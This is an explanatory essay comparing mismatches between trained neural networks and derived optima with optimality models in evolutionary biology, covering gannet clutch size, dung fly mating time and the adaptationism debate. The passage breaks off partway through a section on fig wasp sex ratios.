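# What It Shows When a Trained Neural Network Does Not Match the Predicted Optimum

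## What is a derived optimum, and when does a trained network fail to match it?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training automatically adjusts those numbers until the program does some task well. For a few tasks, mostly small and artificial ones, researchers can also work out on paper which solution is best, given a stated objective and a stated set of possible solutions. This is the derived optimum. The trained solution is what the network computes and represents after training, as researchers measure it, and any difference between the two is a mismatch. Mismatches matter to interpretability research, which tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their answers. A derived optimum gives researchers something definite to look for inside the network, and if they don't find it, they have to explain why.

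### How training works

The network's weights are its adjustable numbers. Its architecture fixes which calculations it performs and where each weight enters. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares this to fitting a curve to data points. Choosing a straight line rather than a cubic is like choosing an architecture, and finding the line's slope and intercept is like setting the weights. The loss measures how badly the network does, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it.

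Most networks train by gradient descent. The gradient measures how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. The algorithm moves every weight a short step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual version, estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples.

The procedure compares the current weights only with close neighbours, so it can stop at a local minimum, a setting that no nearby setting improves on, even if a better one exists elsewhere. A global minimum is a setting that no other setting improves on, though others may be equally good.

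Training starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so training with different seeds repeats the same experiment. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared language models trained with ten seeds at each of five sizes and found the results largely stable, with some exceptions.

### What a derivation assumes

Every derived optimum rests on an objective, a set of possible solutions, and an assumption that training finds the best solution in the set. The objective and the set define a mathematical problem, but the assumption about training is an empirical claim, so a correct proof can still lead to a false prediction.

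Take a source that emits a string of 0s and 1s and switches value at each step with probability 0.9. A network reads the string so far and gives a probability for the next bit. Its loss at each step is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that actually came, in units called nats. If the network always gives probability r to a switch, its average loss is

−0.9 ln r − 0.1 ln(1 − r).

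This loss is smallest at r = 0.9, where it equals 0.325 nats. It rises to 0.362 at r = 0.8 and to 0.470 at r = 0.99, where the rare non-switches incur a very large loss. A network that always answers 0.5 has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. This is the best a predictor can do without using earlier bits, because 0s and 1s are equally common over a long string. The gap of 0.368 nats between this loss and the minimum is exactly the information that each bit carries about the next.

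The objective here is the average loss on this source. The set of possible solutions was implicitly every conceivable predictor, but a real network can compute only some of them. The transformer is the architecture behind current language models, and its attention layers let the calculation at one position draw on earlier positions. *Attention with Markov* (Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) gives weights with which a single-layer transformer reproduces the switching probabilities exactly, so the 0.325 solution is among those it can compute. This does not show that gradient descent will find that solution, and in one common variant of the architecture, training often ends at the 0.5 solution instead.

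### Three kinds of mismatch

The most obvious mismatch is a higher loss than the optimum's. A network with a loss of 0.693 on the bit source, where the optimal loss is 0.325, has not matched the optimum, and we can tell without looking inside it.

A network can also reach the best loss and still differ from the derived optimum on inputs that were not in training. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. They chose training strings for which two rules gave the same answers. One rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The other also requires proper nesting. They then tested the networks on strings where the rules give different answers, such as ")(", which has equal numbers of each but in the wrong order.

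Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On new strings, the networks fell into clusters. Some followed the counting rule, some followed the nesting rule, and a small group used only the first symbol. Single-layer networks never learned nesting. Networks with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the seed and on settings such as weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Equal accuracy does not guarantee equal loss, so the experiment does not demonstrate a strict tie, but it does show that the training strings do little to determine which rule a network learns. A researcher who had correctly derived that the best classifier checks nesting would still have been wrong to expect networks to learn it, since counting is just as accurate on the training distribution.

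Two networks can also give the same output for every input and differ inside. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked this out exactly for two-layer linear networks. If the first layer's output is scrambled by any reversible transformation and the second layer undoes it, the overall function stays the same, so the internal representations can vary widely. In one of their examples, the network correctly places items in a hierarchy while its internal representations of the items, plotted as points, trace the outline of an elephant. Requiring good performance on new data or robustness to noisy inputs did not remove this freedom. Requiring robustness to noise in the weights did restrict it, and forced the internal representations to reflect the task.

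Differences in behaviour on new inputs and differences in mechanism can both occur at a global minimum, with no fault in training, because the loss is a function of outputs on the training distribution and of nothing else. Any two rules that agree there get the same loss, as do any two sets of weights that compute the same rule. The bit source has ties of this sort too. Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Local to Global*, reduced the single-layer transformer to two weights, e and w, plus an offset that adjusts to suit them. For a switching probability of 0.9, their formula makes every pair that satisfies

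e²(1 + 2w|w|) = −ln 81

a global minimum. The pair e = 2.10, w = −1 satisfies it to rounding, and so does e = 0.79, w = −2. Both networks give 0.9 to a switch, every time. The derivation in the previous section correctly predicts that output. It offers no grounds at all for predicting w.

Even when many solutions tie for the lowest loss, training can favor some of them. In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained networks to copy their input, using training targets that contained random noise. In the one-dimensional case, the network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the loss is lowest wherever ab = 1. The obvious prediction is a = b = 1, which the architecture produces when all its weights are zero, but a = 2 with b = ½ gives the same loss. Gradient descent first reached the curve of tied solutions and then drifted along it to either a = b = 1 or a =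 b = −1.

The cause is the training method's finite steps and random batches. Together they act roughly like an extra penalty proportional to the average squared size of the gradient on a batch. For a batch of one example, that average along the curve is 4(a² + 1/a²), which is 8 at a = 1 and 17 at a = 2.

With more dimensions and uneven noise, the obvious prediction fails. The first layer stretches each coordinate by the fourth root of its noise variance, and the second layer undoes the stretching, so the network copies the input unchanged. A coordinate with sixteen times the noise variance of another is stretched twice as much. A researcher who expected zero weights would find that the network computes the right function by a different mechanism.

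### Four diagnoses

Researchers can explain a mismatch in four ways:

- The objective was wrong: training in fact favoured something other than the quantity in the calculation. What it did favour is the effective objective, which includes penalties, quirks of the data and preferences of the training method.
- A constraint was missing: the calculation allowed solutions that the network cannot implement.
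- Optimization failed: a better solution was available under the same objective and constraints, and training did not reach it.
- The feature has a non-adaptive cause: it comes from something other than its contribution to the objective, such as chance at the start of training or a by-product of another feature.

Suppose a network answers 0.5 on the bit source instead of the predicted 0.9. If training penalized large weights heavily enough, 0.5 may have been the best answer under the full training objective, and the calculation used the wrong objective. If the network had no access to earlier bits, 0.5 was the best it could do, and the calculation left out that constraint. If neither is true, the network could have learned to answer 0.9, and optimization failed.

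When a derivation leaves out a constraint, researchers can sometimes add it and derive the optimum again. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) did this in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* for transformers trained on a family of artificial sequences. They modified the equations for optimal prediction to fit what attention can compute, and the modified theory predicted the networks' attention patterns in detail.

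A non-adaptive cause is a different sort of explanation, because all three parts of the derivation may be correct and what the feature is good for still doesn't explain it. In the two-weight model of the bit source, the starting weights determine which of the tied pairs a run reaches, so it would be a mistake to ask what w = −2 is for. A single result can also need more than one diagnosis. In the copying network, the effective objective explains why runs end at a = 1 or a = −1, and the starting weights explain which of the two a run reaches.

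### Training and natural selection

Biologists have argued over the same problem for decades. An optimality model in biology predicts a trait by finding the available variant with the highest fitness, and John Maynard Smith divided such models into similar parts. *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) compares a network's architecture to an organism's anatomy, its objective to a goal related to fitness, and its training algorithm to evolution together with learning during life.

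The two processes are most alike in how they can miss the optimum. Neither guarantees the best solution, because either can stop short or settle at a local optimum. In both, several solutions can also be equally good. Cao and Yamins argue that when a task has many dissimilar solutions, which one emerges is largely a historical accident. Hard tasks have fewer solutions than easy ones, so they expect optimality reasoning to explain more about a system that can sort photographs into a thousand categories than about one that only tells two simple shapes apart.

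Gradient descent improves a single network by calculating which way to change it, whereas selection works without such a calculation, because some variants in a population reproduce more than others.

An investigator can also know more about how a network was trained than about how an organism evolved. A biologist has to infer what selection favoured in the past, while an engineer writes the network's stated objective in code. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that the architecture, data, objective and learning rule are all explicit, and that researchers can record every weight and gradient during training. Researchers can also repeat the training, which nobody can do with the evolution of the vertebrate eye. Li and colleagues, for example, trained fifteen networks for each combination of settings, varying only the starting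 weights and the order of the data.

Yet the effective objective may be unknown even when the training code is available. The code did not contain the extra penalty that Arditi and colleagues identified, and they could calculate its consequences because their network was so simple. For networks that are harder to analyze, *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure such penalties. The researchers reason that if the loss still has a slope at the weights where training ended, an implicit penalty must be offsetting it, so they fit a formula whose slope cancels that of the loss. The method recovered penalties that the experimenters had added themselves. It also gave estimates for dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, in networks too complicated for a derivation.

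The method's central assumption is that the final weights are an exact optimum of some objective. If training stopped early or got stuck, the remaining gradient of the loss may not reflect any penalty, and Rudoler and colleagues list optimization error among the possible reasons for a poor fit. A good fit is not conclusive either, so they recommend removing the training feature under study, adding the estimated penalty explicitly to the loss, and retraining to see whether the same network results.

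## How do biologists use a failed optimality prediction to find constraints?

Rudoler and colleagues estimate a hidden penalty by assuming that a trained network is at an optimum and then inferring which objective it could be optimal for. Evolutionary biologists have worked in much the same way since at least the 1970s. They calculate which trait would serve an animal best, then measure the animal. If the two disagree, they usually look for something missing from the calculation and rarely conclude that natural selection fell short. Critics have long complained that no result could count against this approach, so it matters exactly what the biologists think they are testing.

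### What the test is about

John Maynard Smith gave the best-known answer in his 1978 review *Optimization Theory in Evolution*, where he argued that an optimality model rests on assumptions about constraints, a criterion and heredity. The constraints determine which variants are possible and what each would achieve. The criterion is the quantity that selection maximizes. It is often a stand-in for fitness, such as food gathered per hour, because fitness is hard to measure. The assumptions about heredity have to allow the best variant to spread from parents to offspring. In a derivation for a neural network, the counterparts are roughly the set of possible solutions, the objective, and the assumption that training finds the best of those solutions.

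If the prediction fails, at least one of these assumptions is wrong. The failure doesn't test the general claim that nature optimizes, because the biologist took that claim for granted to make the prediction. Maynard Smith and Geoff Parker, a biologist who studied mating in dung flies, similarly argued in 1990 that the purpose of optimization models is to test our insight into the constraints on evolution and improve our understanding of adaptations, not to demonstrate that nature is optimal. Rice (2012), in *Optimality Explanations*, observes that few biologists, if any, use the models to test adaptationism, although Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober have proposed a way to do so.

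Amundson, in *Two Concepts of Constraint* (1994), takes a simple example from David Stephens and John Krebs's book on foraging. A bird feeds at a poor source of food while a rich one is available, which no sensible foraging model predicts. By investigating the failed prediction, the modeller may discover that the bird cannot see the difference between the two. The modeller then adds this limit on the bird's eyesight to the model, recalculates, and finds that the bird is doing as well as it can.

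Real cases are messier, and some of the best known are still instructive because biologists disagreed about the repair.

### Why gannets lay one egg

The ornithologist David Lack argued that selection should lead birds to lay the number of eggs that yields the most surviving young. Gannets, which are large seabirds, lay one egg, so by Lack's argument they should be unable to raise two chicks. But Nelson (1964), in *Factors Influencing Clutch-Size and Chick Growth in the North Atlantic Gannet*, reported that gannets in Scotland could hatch two eggs and rear both young if the chicks were the same age. Nelson put the reproductive advantage of twins at 76%.

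Lack proposed that one egg was the best number when food was scarcer, and that the birds had not yet adapted to a recent improvement in their environment. This could be true, but it assumes that one egg was optimal under past conditions that are hard to observe. It also implies that birds laying two eggs should now be leaving more descendants and becoming more common, provided that such birds exist and pass the habit on. In the related Cape gannet, barely one clutch in a hundred contains two eggs, and some of those probably include an egg from a neighbour's nest, so selection may have very little variation to act on.

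Jarvis, who studied Cape gannets in South Africa in the 1970s, offered a different explanation. Twins there were underweight when they left the nest. Since a young gannet's chance of surviving its first year depends on its weight when it leaves, two light chicks may be worth less than one heavy one. On this account, the criterion was wrong because counting the chicks that leave the nest overstates the value of the second.

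Jarvis's answer has better evidence behind it. Lack explained the single egg by an improved environment, but the main evidence for that improvement was the single egg itself. Researchers can check whether chicks are underweight by weighing them, whatever the clutch size. But Jarvis's data come from Cape gannets, a different species from the birds in Scotland, so they show a plausible disadvantage of raising twins without settling the original case. Twins also do worse in Australasian gannets, where they develop more slowly, reach lower maximum weights and survive less often than single chicks.

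Raising two chicks may also harm the parents, as Nelson had suggested. Bouillet (2018) compared gannet pairs raising two chicks with other pairs and found that the twins grew much less, while their parents spent less time feeding themselves and ended the season lighter. This could matter a good deal for a long-lived bird. If an adult's risk of dying is the same every year, its expected number of breeding seasons is one divided by that risk. A habit that raises yearly output by 76% therefore leaves lifetime output unchanged if it also raises the yearly risk of death by 76%, for example from 6% to 10.6%. Bouillet's finding of weight loss doesn't show that the risk of death rises by anywhere near that much, but it gives biologists a reason to measure whether raising twins reduces the parents' survival.

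### How long dung flies mate

Parker's model of dung fly mating is the standard example of an optimality model whose prediction is nearly right. Males of the yellow dung fly gather around fresh cattle dung, where females lay their eggs. Females mate repeatedly, and the last male fertilizes about 80% of the eggs. A male who mates for longer fertilizes more eggs, but each extra minute adds less than the one before, and he could spend that minute looking for another female.

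Parker found that a male spends 156 minutes, on average, searching for a female and guarding her after mating. If a mating of c minutes fertilizes g(c) eggs, then over many such cycles the male fertilizes eggs at a rate of

g(c) / (156 + c).

The rate is highest where g′(c) = g(c) / (156 + c). At that point, one more minute of mating adds as many eggs as an average minute of the whole cycle, and after that the male does better to leave. Rice gives the optimum as 41 minutes and *Evolutionary insight from a humble fly* (Simmons, Parker and Hosken, 2020) gives it as 42, but real matings last about 36 minutes.

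The size of this miss depends on what one measures. Suppose g(c) is proportional to 1 − e^(−kc), a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. Setting k to 0.0635 per minute puts the optimum at 41 minutes. A male who stops at 36 minutes mates for 12% less time than the optimum, but his rate of fertilization is only about half a percent below the maximum. Selection for the last five minutes would therefore be weak, and a small omission from the model could explain the difference.

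Parker and others tried several explanations for the mismatch. The calculation above leaves out how one male's best mating time depends on what other males do. The first dung fly model had included this, but when researchers added it to the later, simpler model, the prediction barely changed. They also considered virgin females. A male gains fertilizations faster with a virgin and should leave her after about 11 minutes. But because only about 3% of the females arriving at the dung are virgins, the optimum is still 41.5 minutes if males can't tell them apart.

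From the 1990s, researchers turned to differences between flies, which gave them many more predictions to check than a single average did. Small males mate for longer than large ones. Simmons and colleagues attribute this to small males transferring sperm more slowly and needing more time to find and guard a female because they lose more fights. A model with these two effects fitted well except for very small males, which mated for much less time than it predicted.

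In that model, incoming sperm pushed rival sperm directly out of the female's storage organs. Studies of tissue and of isotope-labelled sperm indicated that sperm instead enter a separate chamber first, and that movements of the female's ducts then carry them into storage. When the researchers simulated this indirect route using measured quantities, the predicted mating times were close to those observed for males of all natural sizes.

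The same mechanism helped explain how mating time varies with female size. Larger females carry more eggs, which makes a long mating more worthwhile, but they also have larger sperm stores, which take longer to refill. With both facts included, the model correctly predicted how long matings last and how steeply mating time rises with female size. It was slightly less accurate for males that seize a female while she is already laying. Their mating time rises with the number of eggs she has left, but a little less steeply than predicted.

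The method worked about as well here as it can. The modellers had left out a physical limit on how sperm reach storage. Other researchers found evidence for that limit without using mating times, and adding it to the model improved predictions for flies that the earlier version had got wrong.

### Can a biologist always rescue the optimum?

Gordon Orians and Nolan Pearson studied birds that carry food back to a nest. Their model predicted that birds would bring back larger prey when they foraged farther away, because a tiny insect provides too little food to justify a long flight. The birds did choose larger prey at greater distances, but the increase in size differed from the prediction.

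A modeller could respond by supposing that visits to the nest also protect the chicks from predators, which changes how long it pays a bird to hold out for larger prey. If that didn't work, the modeller could add something else. The geneticist Richard Lewontin thought this was the trouble with the whole approach. He argued that for any trait, a biologist can invent a "problem" to which the trait is the best solution, so the belief that the trait is optimal survives every observation. Amundson clarifies that Lewontin's later critique with Stephen Jay Gould accepted that biologists do refute particular adaptive hypotheses. Lewontin and Gould objected that biologists always replace a refuted adaptive hypothesis with another one.

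Maynard Smith replied that there is nothing wrong with revising a model after it fails, as scientists in every field do. But the data that prompted the revision cannot also confirm it, so the revised model has to be tested against other data.

The dung fly example shows why he insisted on this. With the illustrative curve above, there are at least two easy ways to move the optimum from 41 minutes to 36. We could suppose that searching and guarding take 103 minutes instead of 156, or keep that figure and make the returns from mating level off about a fifth faster. Either change gives a perfect fit, but the fit is not evidence for the change, because the new number was chosen to produce it. Timing more searches or measuring the fertilization curve again would provide evidence.

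Research on dung flies includes both good and weak revisions by this standard. Anatomical evidence supported indirect sperm transfer before anyone used it to predict mating times across the full range of male sizes. The explanation for matings away from the dung is weaker. Simmons and colleagues explain that these matings should be shorter than usual if males meet virgins equally often in both places, because a female mated elsewhere will probably mate again before she lays. They should be longer if staying away from the dung is a separate tactic, because such males may have to search longer for a mate. In experiments, matings without dung present were 10% longer. That fits the second version, but the opposite result would have fitted the first, so the agreement is weak evidence until someone finds out independently how males divide their time.

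Lewontin's charge is too strong when applied to individual models, though, because models that assume optimality can make different predictions. A rival model in *On the copulation duration of the yellow dung fly (scathophaga stercoraria)* also treats mating time as optimal, but it includes each male's sperm reserves and assumes that males optimize over a day. It predicts that larger males mate for longer, whereas Simmons and colleagues report that smaller males do.

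His charge does hold against the general belief that nature optimizes, and Maynard Smith more or less concedes this in his defence. Repairing a model can't support that belief if no failed prediction would count against it. A biologist who has repaired the dung fly model five times has learned a lot about dung flies, but the only new reason to expect optimality in the next species is that the method was productive.

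### Three things adaptationism can mean

Much of the argument between Lewontin and his opponents was at cross purposes, because "adaptationism" can refer to a claim about nature, a view about what matters in biology, or a piece of advice. Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, separates them:

- Empirical adaptationism is the claim that selection is so powerful, and variation so little constrained, that selection alone largely predicts and explains the outcome of evolution.
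- Explanatory adaptationism is the view that the apparent design of organisms, and their fit to their environments, is the big question in biology, and that selection is uniquely important because it answers that question.
- Methodological adaptationism is the recommendation that biologists approach organisms by looking for adaptation and good design.

None of these implies another. Godfrey-Smith suspects that Richard Dawkins usually holds the explanatory view without the empirical one. According to the neutral theory of molecular evolution, most genetic variation at the molecular level comes from mutation and chance rather than selection. This counts against empirical adaptationism, but Dawkins can accept it because even if selection explains only 1% of molecular change, that 1% may be what produces eyes and wings. George Williams may illustrate another combination. He favoured explanations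 by selection but thought that biologists should invoke adaptation only when they had to, which is close to the opposite of the methodological advice.

Strictly speaking, Maynard Smith's practice needs only methodological adaptationism, the advice to start by assuming optimality. Godfrey-Smith reports an argument, which he owes partly to the philosopher Kim Sterelny, for following this advice even if selection is not nearly all-powerful. If constraints from genetics and development are common but hard to see directly, a biologist who starts by assuming optimality will notice when an organism departs from the optimum. The departure is evidence that something else is at work, and its form may suggest where to look. On this argument, this heuristic use of optimality is most valuable if empirical adaptationism is false, because there are then more constraints to find.

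This method must have a limit, since Maynard Smith himself accepted that optimization methods would be useless if organisms were not fairly well adapted. The observed mating time of 36 minutes is informative because it is close to the predicted 41 and varies with body size roughly as the theory predicts. If mating times had ranged from a minute to a day with no pattern, the gap between prediction and observation would have been enormous, but it would not have helped biologists identify a particular constraint. The heuristic works best when selection has brought a trait most of the way to the optimum and an identifiable constraint has kept it from going further.

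The other common defence of the method is its track record. Ernst Mayr claimed that asking what an organ is for had been the basis of every advance in physiology for centuries. Many readers will doubt the word "every", but Godfrey-Smith regards this as a reasonable kind of argument. He notes two replies. Gould and Lewontin thought that the method encouraged bad habits, particularly saving a hypothesis with ad hoc additions. Lewontin also suggested that the method might have been fruitful once and that biology had since outgrown it. Neither reply affects the narrower argument about hidden constraints, which depends on whether departures from the optimum reveal them.

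### Constraints that cost nothing

Stephens and Krebs made a much bolder claim for the heuristic. They wrote that without a model of good design, biologists would have no basis for proposing a constraint of any kind. Amundson replies that they have only one kind of constraint in mind.

A constraint on adaptation, such as a bird's inability to distinguish two kinds of food, stops an organism from being as fit as it could otherwise be. A constraint on form limits the shapes or patterns that an organism's development can produce, whether or not the missing ones would have made the organism fitter. Developmental biologists, who study how an embryo grows into an adult, mostly care about constraints on form. These may reduce fitness, but when they don't, an optimality model gives no sign of them.

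Amundson's main example is the arrangement of leaves around a stem. In many plants the leaves form a spiral described by a fraction such as 3/5, meaning the spiral circles the stem three times, over five leaves, before one leaf sits exactly above another. The numbers in these fractions come from the Fibonacci series (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each number being the sum of the previous two). Chauncey Wright, an early supporter of Darwin, proposed an adaptive explanation. The fractions approach an angle of about 137.5 degrees between successive leaves, and at exactly that angle no leaf would lie directly above another and shade it from an overhead sun.

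This explanation has a serious problem in that plants most often use the low-numbered fractions, in which leaves frequently overlap. Another serious problem is that infinitely many other angles would prevent exact overlap just as well, so even if avoiding shade explained why plants use an angle of this sort, it wouldn't explain why they use this one.

In the 1980s, Karl Niklas simulated plants with different leaf arrangements and found that some catch less light than others. But a plant can make up for the loss by changing the distance between its leaves or the angle at which they tilt, and these traits respond to selection more readily than the spiral does. Niklas concluded that the spiral was, strictly speaking, a "limiting factor" and not a developmental constraint, because plants can compensate for it. Graeme Mitchison had modeled how the spiral forms. In his model, existing leaves and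 the tip of the stem release a substance that prevents new leaves from growing nearby, and each new leaf appears at the first spot where the concentration falls low enough. This mechanism and many others like it produce Fibonacci spirals, and the size of the Fibonacci numbers in the spiral depends on how fast the growing tip expands.

Mitchison explained a constraint without asking whether the spiral benefited the plant, so Stephens and Krebs's claim is false as stated. An optimality model of light capture could make a correct prediction for the plant as a whole. A biologist who relied on failed predictions would then have no reason to suspect that the leaves could grow only in certain patterns.

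A defender of the heuristic could say that Niklas chose the wrong trait. If he had held leaf spacing and tilt fixed and derived the best leaf arrangement, the prediction would have failed, and the failure would have pointed to the spiral. This reply is fair, but it only narrows the objection, because what the method detects still depends on which traits the modeller allows to vary. Amundson complains that Niklas grouped the spiral with exactly those traits that compensate for it, although nothing in the plant's development ties them together. And if every possible arrangement had caught the same amount of light, no choice of traits would have revealed the constraint.

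The single-layer networks of Li and colleagues had a comparable limit. They never learned the nesting rule, but their accuracy on familiar strings did not show this. The researchers found the gap only because they trained many networks and looked at the range of rules the networks had learned.

Pere Alberch proposed a similar test for animals in 1982, as a thought experiment. The forms of living things fall into clusters with large gaps between them. Alberch imagined breeding the members of one cluster for many generations, with as much mutation and as little selection as possible. The gaps would fill up if selection had created them by eliminating badly adapted forms, but most would remain if development cannot produce the intermediate forms. The test doesn't require working out which form is best.

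### Which question comes first?

Some adaptationists would answer that a constraint with no effect on fitness doesn't matter. Novick, in *One Kind of Adaptationism*, attributes this view to Hudson Reeve and Paul Sherman, who recommend imagining that the missing variant arose by mutation and competed with the existing trait. If the variant would have lost, they argue, developmental constraint is irrelevant to why the existing trait is there.

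Amundson points out that this experiment can be hard to run even in imagination. Four-limbed animals have a single bone in the upper part of each limb, and development probably rules out a pair. No animals with two such bones exist to observe, and it is difficult to see what evidence could show whether the group as a whole would have done better with them. Novick makes the more basic objection that Reeve and Sherman assume from the start that a constraint deserves attention only if it affects fitness, which developmental biologists deny.

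The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd makes a related objection, which Novick discusses. Adaptationists begin by asking what a trait is for. Lloyd would instead ask which evolutionary factors account for the trait's form and distribution, leaving open whether selection is the main one. She thinks the adaptationist method is not especially good even at identifying adaptations. She also objects that starting with the trait's function ranks the possible answers in advance, because biologists then consider chance and development only after an adaptive explanation has run into problems.

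Novick poses a dilemma for methodological adaptationism, the advice to start from optimality. Whether a method is good depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to find out what part selection played in a trait's evolution, starting from optimality may well be a good method, but then the advice covers only one question among many, and a biologist who thinks development is more important could consistently follow it. If the advice is meant for evolutionary research in general, it depends on the assumption that the role of selection is the central question, which is explanatory adaptationism. Novick agrees with Godfrey-Smith that the three views are logically independent, but concludes that in practice the arguments for the other two rely on the explanatory one.

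The dilemma is only a minor problem for the dung fly research. Parker wanted to know why matings last as long as they do, and the modest version of the advice is enough for that question. He did not need to believe that fertilization rates are the most important thing about flies. The objection is stronger against Mayr, who replied to Gould and Lewontin's list of alternatives to adaptation that all of them ultimately involve natural selection and so belong within the adaptationist programme. His reply assumes that wherever selection is involved, it is what needs explaining, which may not be true.

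Novick describes another possible order, in which a biologist first establishes what range of variation is possible and only then asks whether the trait is an adaptation. This order can be compatible with the heuristic. The dung fly model's trouble with very small males could not by itself have shown how sperm travel through the female's body. Researchers learned this by studying tissue and labelled sperm, work that someone interested in mechanisms might have done anyway. Their findings let the modellers replace an assumption about displacement with the sperm's actual route.

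## Can a failed prediction count against the power of selection itself?

Maynard Smith assumed optimality in order to test the rest of the model, so a failed prediction never counted against selection. In *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism* (1994), the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober argue that researchers should test whether a trait is optimal instead of assuming it. If Lewontin's complaint about endless adaptive stories makes adaptationism untestable, then the rival view that several forces have contributed significantly to evolution is untestable too, because stories about chance and constraint are just as easy to invent.

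### Three claims about a trait

Orzack and Sober distinguish three claims that a biologist might make about a trait:

- U: natural selection played some role in its evolution.
- I: natural selection was an important cause of its evolution.
- O: natural selection is a sufficient explanation of its evolution, and the trait is locally optimal.

O implies I, and I implies U. "Locally optimal" means better than the alternatives available to the population. Elephants might escape predators more easily if they could fly, but this doesn't show that any trait of real elephants is suboptimal.

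U can be true when I is false. Suppose a gene variant gives its carriers a fitness advantage s in a population with N breeding members. Gene frequencies also change by chance, through genetic drift, and drift outweighs selection when 2Ns is far below 1. With an advantage of 0.0001 and 100 breeders, 2Ns is 0.02. Selection is still acting, but a biologist could predict the outcome just as well without considering it. With a million breeders, 2Ns is 200, and ignoring selection would be a serious mistake. When 2Ns is about 1, selection and drift both matter, so I is true and O is false.

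I can also be true without O when there is no drift. In parts of Africa, people with one sickle-cell gene and one ordinary gene have an advantage over people with two copies of either. But when two people with one of each have children, on average half the children inherit two copies of the same version, so selection can't spread the fittest combination to everyone.

Orzack and Sober define adaptationism as the claim that O is true of most traits above the molecular level. This is close to what Godfrey-Smith calls empirical adaptationism.

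### What a test of O requires

To test O, a biologist needs a model in which selection is the only evolutionary force, with no mutation, migration, drift or genetic constraints on the trait. Orzack and Sober call this a censored model, and every optimality model is one. A censored model still needs some background assumptions. Many sex-ratio models, for example, assume that all mothers have equally large broods. If the censored model fits so well that adding the missing forces could not significantly improve its predictions, selection is a sufficient explanation.

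The biologist has to measure the fit quantitatively and should decide in advance what would count as a bad fit. Otherwise, people can disagree about whether the same data match a prediction, as Orzack and Sober show with John Werren's data on sex ratios in a parasitic wasp. Two authors wrote that the data met the predictions with "incredible precision", and a third, whose graph omitted some of the most deviant points, also saw a close match. A fourth saw "a great deal of scatter".

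Even an exact match to the population average isn't enough. Suppose a model predicts that animals will do A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time. Every animal might mix the two behaviours in these proportions, or 40% of the animals might always do A while the rest always do B. The averages are identical, but in the second population selection doesn't explain why one animal does A and its neighbour does B. Orzack and Sober therefore require repeated measurements of individuals, or of strains that each descend from a single female, to check that the prediction fits all of them equally well. (Training runs with different seeds could serve as the individuals in an equivalent test for networks.)

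The possible results support different claims:

| Result of the test | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The amount is right, and individuals fit the prediction equally well | U, I and O are true |
| The amount is right for the population, but individuals differ in how well they fit | U and I are true, O is false |
| The amount is right, but the data cover only the population or an average | U and I are true, O remains open |
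| The direction is right but the amount is wrong | U and I are true, O is false |
| Both the direction and the amount are wrong | I and O are false, U may still be true |

By these rules, the prediction that dung flies mate for 41 minutes could have supported I at most, because it concerned an average.

The verdicts depend on the model biologists have at the time, and a better model may reverse them. Orzack and Sober accept that a modeller can rescue O by adding a constraint, provided there is independent evidence for the constraint and the new model fits all individuals equally well. The later dung fly research partly met these conditions by explaining why males of different sizes mate for different lengths of time. Orzack and Sober reject calling a trait optimal while individuals still differ in ways the model doesn't predict.

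### Two studies that met the standard

Orzack and Sober looked at hundreds of tests of optimality models and found only two sets of studies that included both the quantitative comparison and the comparison of individuals.

One was on the digger wasp *Sphex ichneumoneus*. A female can dig her own nest or enter another female's, and she makes about twelve of these decisions in her six-week life. Either way she stocks the nest with katydids and will probably lay an egg there unless another female drives her out. Brockmann, Grafen and Dawkins built a model that predicts the best mix of digging and entering. In a New Hampshire population the observed behaviour was close to the prediction (chi-squared 0.608 with one degree of freedom). If the model were right, chance alone would produce a mismatch at least this large about 44% of the time. Individual females did not differ significantly in how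 they mixed the two behaviours, so Orzack and Sober accept O for this population. Brockmann, Grafen and Dawkins could not reconcile the model with data from Michigan.

The New Hampshire result is good evidence but not overwhelming. Twelve decisions are too few to learn much about any one female. If she had a one-half chance of entering a nest at each decision, she would still make between three and nine entries in 96% of lifetimes. Comparing many females at once is more sensitive, but real differences between them could still go unnoticed. Orzack and Sober acknowledge that, in general, studying too few individuals makes them look alike and so favours the optimality model. They ask researchers to use similar sample sizes across studies.

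Orzack and colleagues did the other set of studies, on the parasitic wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*, which lays its eggs in other insects. They compared twelve strains, each descended from one female, and measured the proportion of sons that females produced when alone, when another wasp had already used the host, and when various numbers of other females were present. For most strains the proportions changed in the predicted direction but by the wrong amounts, and some strains fitted much better than others. When other females were present, a perfect match to the optimal pattern would have given a correlation of 1. The researchers required only that the margin of error around each strain's correlation include 0.95, and none of the twelve met this standard. Orzack and Sober conclude that I is true of these traits and O is not. They think it likely, though unproven, that the wasps' genetics prevented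 selection from producing the best behaviour in every strain.

### Right direction, wrong amount

The theory behind the *Nasonia* predictions comes from William Hamilton. When brothers compete with each other for mates, a mother gains little from extra sons and does better to produce more daughters. This applies to fig wasps, whose offspring mate inside the fig where they hatched. Suppose n mothers lay equally large broods in one fig. If one mother makes a fraction r of her brood sons while the others make a fraction q, her success is proportional to

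(1 − r) + [r / (r + (n − 1)q)] × [(1 − r) + (n − 1)(1 − q)].

The first term counts her daughters, and the rest is her sons' share of all the matings in the fig. If every mother produces a fraction (n − 1)/2n of sons, none can gain by changing her own fraction. The fraction is zero for a lone mother, though in practice she needs a few sons to fertilize her daughters. It is 25% for two mothers and 37.5% for four, and it approaches 50% as more mothers arrive.

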